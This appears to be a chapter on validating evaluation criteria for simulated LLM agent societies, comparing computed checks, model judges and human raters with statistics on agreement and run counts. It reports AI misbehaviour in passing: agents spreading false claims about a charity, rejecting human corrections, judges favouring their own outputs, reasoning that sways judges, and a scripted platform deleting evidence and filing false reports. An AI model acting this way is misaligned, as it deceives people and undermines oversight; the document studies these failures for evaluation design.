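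People who design psychological tests call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence for it:

- Content: the measure covers the whole concept, not only the part that is easy to measure.
- Criterion: the result matches an independent sign of the same thing. In the fishery, a society that passes after 12 rounds should usually still be alive after 50.
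- Convergent and discriminant: the measure correlates with related measures and doesn't correlate with unrelated ones.

AI researchers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition or none at all, and nearly half came with no evidence of validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which looks for convergent and discriminant evidence in 56 benchmarks, notes that general ability may drive scores on many of them at once. A more capable model might both preserve the lake and write kinder messages, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that the stock measures kindness.

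### Societies with known answers

The most direct way to test the criteria is to build societies for which the correct verdict is known in advance. A designer can take a run that passes, change one thing, simulate the consequences, and check whether the expected condition fails.

| Change to a run that passes | Should fail | Should still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agents empty the lake in round 12 | Non-depletion | Survival, gain through ruin |
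| E has no savings and misses its catch in round 6, and nobody else changes anything | Survival | Non-depletion, gain through ruin |
| E misses its catch in round 6, and A steals the 7 fish E had saved | Survival, gain through ruin | Non-depletion |
| The agents get new names, and the log lists them in a different order | None | All three |

The original run is an essential control, as Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows with an experiment on model judges. Mohammadi wrote a scripted customer-support agent that always follows the procedure, and a program that inserts one fault into a correct run, such as a refund without the required check. There were six kinds of fault, with 50 examples of each, and 100 clean runs. Four kinds left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each of these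 kinds, which looks like partial success. But it flagged the clean originals just as often, because it was reading identical text. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean originals flagged},$$

which was zero here. A survival check that failed every society would catch every bad one and also score zero.

Societies built to test the criteria contain only the faults that somebody thought of. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes, a rule checker found 13 failures, all caused by stopping too early. A designer should therefore also read ordinary runs and try out societies that seem plainly bad but break no condition. One example is the Gemini town in *Emergence World*, where all ten residents stayed alive amid constant theft and assault. It reveals a gap in what the criteria cover,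 which debugging would not find.

Some small changes should never affect a verdict, such as renaming the agents or recording fish in kilograms with the floor converted to match. Other changes alter choices the designer could reasonably have made differently, such as using a horizon of 14 rounds instead of 12. For these, it is useful to count how many verdicts flip. If 30 runs in 100 pass at 12 rounds and fail at 14, the pass rate depends heavily on the horizon.

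### Agreement with informed people

The remaining test is to show human judges the logs without the program's verdicts and ask them whether each condition holds. The judges have to know the rules of the world, because someone who doesn't know how fast the fish grow back may think 60 units is plenty for five agents.

Raw agreement is misleading when most runs get the same verdict. If 95% of runs pass, a person who always answers "pass" agrees with the program 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two raters who answer at random but at the same overall rates, then

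$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*AgentLTL* (2026) shows how much difference this makes. It compares a computed check of whether an agent's answer rests on its recorded evidence with a model judge's opinion, for 1,917 answers. The two agree 77.6% of the time. But the check accepts only 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so chance alone would produce agreement of

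$$0.209 \times 0.064 + 0.791 \times 0.936 \approx 0.754,$$

and kappa is about 0.09. The paper's explanation is that the judge treats the check as necessary but not sufficient. Its own figures don't fit that well, since they imply that only about 38% of the answers the judge accepted had passed the check.

The cases where people and the program disagree are worth reading one by one, because a low kappa doesn't show which side is wrong. Some disagreements will come from bugs in the program and some from human mistakes. In the rest, people understood the condition differently from how the designer wrote it down.

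### How many runs are enough

A short perfect record may be luck. If a society passes with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent runs in a row with probability $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which such a streak would have only a 5% chance:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all passed | Pass rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
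| 5 | Above 55% |
| 10 | Above 74% |
| 20 | Above 86% |
| 59 | Above 95% |
| 299 | Above 99% |

The GPT-5.4 Mini groups in Rehm's fishery kept everyone alive in all five runs, which is only enough to support a survival rate above 55%. Showing a rate of at least 95% takes 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs with at most one. The number of runs has to be fixed beforehand, because a designer who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 59 passes in a row from almost any society.

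The run is the unit of analysis because catches within a run are not independent. Five agents over 12 rounds produce 60 catches, but one greedy catch in round 2 affects everything that follows.

Comparing two societies takes more runs than checking one. Rehm's extended-reasoning and treasury conditions each succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, which gives each a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 43%. Distinguishing an 80% pass rate from a 90% pass rate takes about 200 runs of each society. Software benchmarks need fewer runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that about 9 runs per agent can detect an improvement of 2 percentage points, and 36 runs can detect 1 point. But *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) explains that each of those runs covers 500 coding tasks, whereas a run of a society gives a single pass or fail.

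Results can also vary widely between runs of the same society. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' conditions, five runs under identical rules had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. In a second condition, where proving a crime was harder, the counts were 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65. The totals are close, at 260 and 267, but someone who compared only the first run of each condition would conclude that the second condition had less crime, while comparing only the last runs would lead to the opposite conclusion.

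The cost is often manageable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues spent no more than \$14 per run to simulate ten agents for two days, so 59 such runs would cost at most about \$830. When that many runs would be too expensive, a designer can record how far each result was from the threshold, as well as whether the run passed. Five runs that all end with 98 fish in the lake are better evidence than five that all end with 71, even though all ten pass.

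### Results at another group size

All these figures apply only to the society tested. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give a reason to be especially careful about the number of agents. They asked three language models to write strategies for three games and then turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one. Because running code takes little compute, the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents.

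In the main experiment, 512 simulated users each deploy one of the strategies. Users compare earnings and tend to copy the model and attitude of whoever earned more. The table shows welfare after about 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale where 0% is the lowest total the players could have earned and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions double, and everyone shares the result | 65% | 4% |
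| Collective risk: everyone benefits if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource: players harvest a stock that grows back | 91% | 15% |

The rules of the resource game explain part of the fall. Each player chooses between a restrained harvest and one twice as large. If the stock starts full, a single greedy player lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. The extra harvest is the same in both groups, so greed in the larger group is harder to notice and harms the greedy player less. Willis and colleagues add that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose high earnings then lead others to copy them.

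Copying isn't the only cause, because even without it, Gemini's strategies reached only 50% in the resource game in groups of 64 when every strategy was collective. In groups of four, they did well whatever the mix of attitudes. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size, so a single correction for group size wouldn't work for all three models.

These players had two moves, couldn't communicate and never revised their strategies. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risks, not as forecasts. Agents that can talk might cope better in large groups. Still, 59 perfect runs with five agents would not be evidence about a society of 64 agents. The designer has to test at the size of the planned deployment, or at least report the tested size with the verdict.

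### Computed checks compared with judges

Computed checks, model judges and informed people each have advantages.

| | Computed check | Model judge | Informed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing for a log, more for replays | Seconds or minutes per log | Slow and expensive |
| Consistency | Same log, same verdict | Can change with software, wording or order | People disagree |
| Coverage | Only what the designer specified | Anything in the text | The text and its context |
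| Openness to challenge | Anyone can rerun it and dispute the formula | Gives reasons, which may not be the real ones | Will answer questions |
| Resistance to manipulation | Has fixed loopholes | A persuasive log can sway it | Harder to fool in bulk |

In Mohammadi's experiment, a checker with eight fixed rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two, for a total of 200 out of 300. A judge running on Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model, caught 257 of the 300 when told to check each step. Both often missed invented promises in the final reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that nobody had mentioned. The checker caught none of these 50 faults and the judge caught nine, eight of which used the same sentence about a voucher. Adding a rule about the order of steps would have caught every fault of one of the two kinds the checker missed, but it would also have raised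 false alarms on 27 of the 47 ordinary episodes that the checker had passed.

The judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's flags would be wrong. A stronger model would probably catch more faults, while a weaker one did much worse, flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

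The judges' consistency depended on what they could see. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software serving the same model, the step-checking judge gave the same verdict on 392 of 400 runs, but the judge that saw only the reply did so on 289. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separates the judge's noise from the agents' by having a judge score the same recordings three times. Success rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 percentage points, about as much as when the agents repeated the whole test. A computed check would have given the same recordings the same scores each time.

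Model judges agree closely with people on narrow questions about what happened. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judges read records of agents using a computer and decide which subgoal each step served and whether it made progress. Their agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, is between 0.85 and 0.99. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 when the judge has grading notes for each subgoal.

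Agreement falls as questions require more interpretation. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a model label 23 kinds of behaviour in simulations of deception. Kappa is 0.71 between the model and people, close to the 0.79 between people. For failures in multi-agent teams, *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds values from 0.51 to 0.73 between a model and the majority of four experts. One of its questions asks for every invented value in a long transcript. The experts agree with each other at only about 0.40 on that question, so their labels aren't a reliable standard for it. Agreement is lowest in *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which simulates agents finding their way around New York while others try to mislead them. Three model judges rated how susceptible each agent was to manipulation, and their agreement was only 0.20 on a similar scale.

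Judges also tend to favour their own model's work, which matters when the judge and the agents run on the same model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on requirements that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. In the worst case, on code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing output of its own as one from an unrelated model, though its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

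Whether hiding the author's name helps is disputed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where models rank answers to medical questions, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the author, but their judges scored selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognise. Both results make sense if judges prefer their own model's style even when they don't know whose it is. An agent society's log is full of messages, so removing names would probably not be enough, and the judge should come from a different model family.

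*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's written reasoning can also sway a judge even when the agent's actions stay the same. A check on the fish stock doesn't depend on what the agents write, but agents can exploit it in other ways.

### The case for judgment

Some of the worst harms in a society never appear in its accounts. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes several from the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents now share a chat and work towards common goals. In one game, agents secretly rolled a die each day to decide who would be a saboteur. DeepSeek mistook untidy indentation in GPT-5's code for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator later confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let their decision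 stand, and one noted in its memory that Claude Code had made a false claim.

A program would find two valid votes. The survival condition could count the expulsions but would not distinguish fair expulsions from unfair ones. To see the injustice, somebody has to read the evidence behind the votes and recognise that it was worthless.

Deception is partly computable. When one of Borah's kings misstated the size of the pool, a program could compare the announcement with the true figure. It is much harder to detect by program when an agent misleads others using only true statements. The victims may also be outside the society. Agents in the Village once offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity politely declined. The agents then told other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

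Domination is harder still. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Borah's GPT-4o kings left enough for everyone in every run, so the recorded outcomes look good, but the peasants' income depended entirely on the king's restraint. A designer can reveal that dependence by rerunning the simulation with a greedier king. Whether the dependence is objectionable is a moral question, and people accept some forms of dependence, such as a patient's on a surgeon.

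Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues suggest in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that measuring cooperation may take interpretive methods as well as quantitative ones. Interpretive methods can examine what events mean to those involved, whereas a count of messages, for example, can't distinguish a friendship from a sales campaign.

This supports using judgment, but it supports leaving that judgment to a model less strongly. The model judges in *CONSCIENTIA* agreed least on manipulation, and the paper does not base strong claims on their scores. Careful reading of a log can mislead too. The Village's agents once invented a document, spent a day looking for it, and rejected human corrections because their logs showed the search, although the logs proved only that they had searched.

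One response is to let judges gather their own evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators that open files, query databases or rerun steps before deciding. A judge of the fishery could look up the real stock instead of relying on what agents say about it. The survey reports uneven gains over ordinary judges, though mostly on tests of people's preferences, which are not where missing evidence matters most.

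### Letting checks rule out and judges compare

A mixed scheme uses each method for what it does best:

1. A program checks the floors and rules out every run that breaks one. No judge can reinstate it.
2. For the runs that pass, judges receive the log together with computed facts, such as the true stock in each round. They answer narrow questions, for example whether any agent lied about the lake.
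3. Judges compare the remaining runs on whatever the floors leave out.
4. People review a sample of the verdicts, with known faults and their clean originals mixed in.

This order prevents a judge from overlooking a death because the society's conversation is lively. It also saves work. Comparing every pair of 100 runs takes 4,950 comparisons, but only 780 are needed if 40 runs pass the floors.

Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they answered yes-or-no questions about one. Judges from unrelated model families should therefore make the comparisons and see each pair in both orders. Human readers should also review some failed runs, because otherwise nobody will discover that a floor is wrong, as it might be for a society that lost a member in a rescue.

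### Deployed agents

Deployed agents also share resources, including computing power, open-source code and public databases, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call "artificial commons". But outside a simulator, nobody has a complete log of events, knows the rule by which these resources grow, or can repeat a run from the same starting conditions.

Computing services are most like the fishery. Willis and colleagues describe many assistants, each working for a different user, sending requests to the same rate-limited service. If too many use it heavily, everyone has to wait. The provider meters every request, so it can check whether each customer received a minimum level of service, much like the owners' floor of 2 fish a round. However, a limit that resets every minute isn't a stock, because heavy use in one minute doesn't reduce the next minute's allowance, so the floor should apply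 to the service customers receive.

Owners of public websites pay for traffic from agents they didn't invite. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic. Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic's. Site owners can measure the load and any outages from their server logs, but not what the crawlers' operators gained.

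In open-source software, volunteers' time to review contributions is often the scarce resource. If they can review ten a day and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by about 60 a month. The cURL project ended its bug bounty programme in January 2026 after AI-generated reports cut the share of valid submissions from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 294 projects with over two million contributions and reported issues. In 2025 submissions rose, but the projects accepted a smaller share of them. In the forum threads, blogs and mailing list it analyses, volunteers described burnout, and some projects had stopped accepting newcomers, who are also their future reviewers. A condition that covered only the agents would miss these harms to people.

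Afroz and colleagues had no simulator, so they used a statistical model to project how each measure would have developed if earlier trends had continued. One-time contributors' success in getting work accepted was 18% below the projection. This comparison is weaker than counterfactual replay because anything else that changed in 2025 also affects the difference. It also can't attribute one project's decline to one agent. Comparing agents across different projects can be misleading too, because differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long contributions wait for a decision, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). A platform could get better evidence by limiting agents' contributions in randomly chosen weeks and comparing those weeks with the rest, though this too would give only average effects.

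Even counting the members of the population is difficult. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods to search more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 changes made with Claude Code up to late 2025. Most studies rely on searching for the agent's official account, which would have found only 3.3% of these changes. Some agents leave almost no trace because they work under their user's name. Without a list of members, nobody can check whether every agent survived.

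| Condition | What remains checkable | Who can check it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Whether one operator's agents are still running | That operator | Its own records of its agents |
| Minimum service for owners | Whether each customer got its share | The service provider | Usage meters |
| Non-depletion of public code | Backlogs, acceptance rates, departures of reviewers | Maintainers, platforms, outside researchers | Public project histories |
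| Non-depletion of public websites | Load and outages | Site owners and network companies | Server logs |
| No gain through another's ruin | Average harm to a group, seldom a single case | Platforms and researchers | Experiments, or trends before and after a change |

Most of these records belong to a party with a stake in the result. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what can happen when that party cheats. They divided the town's agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform and kept the only log. In the dishonest version, a script let that organisation's agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the others. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. The platform upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and all 55 of the false reports. When each organisation instead checked a shared record for itself, the same tactics produced no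 crimes and no false convictions.

The shared-record system is the paper's own design, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so the results show how the system is meant to work more than how secure it is. But the weakness of a single log applies to computed criteria in general. If only the operator of a deployed society has the data, other people can inspect the formula but have to trust its inputs.
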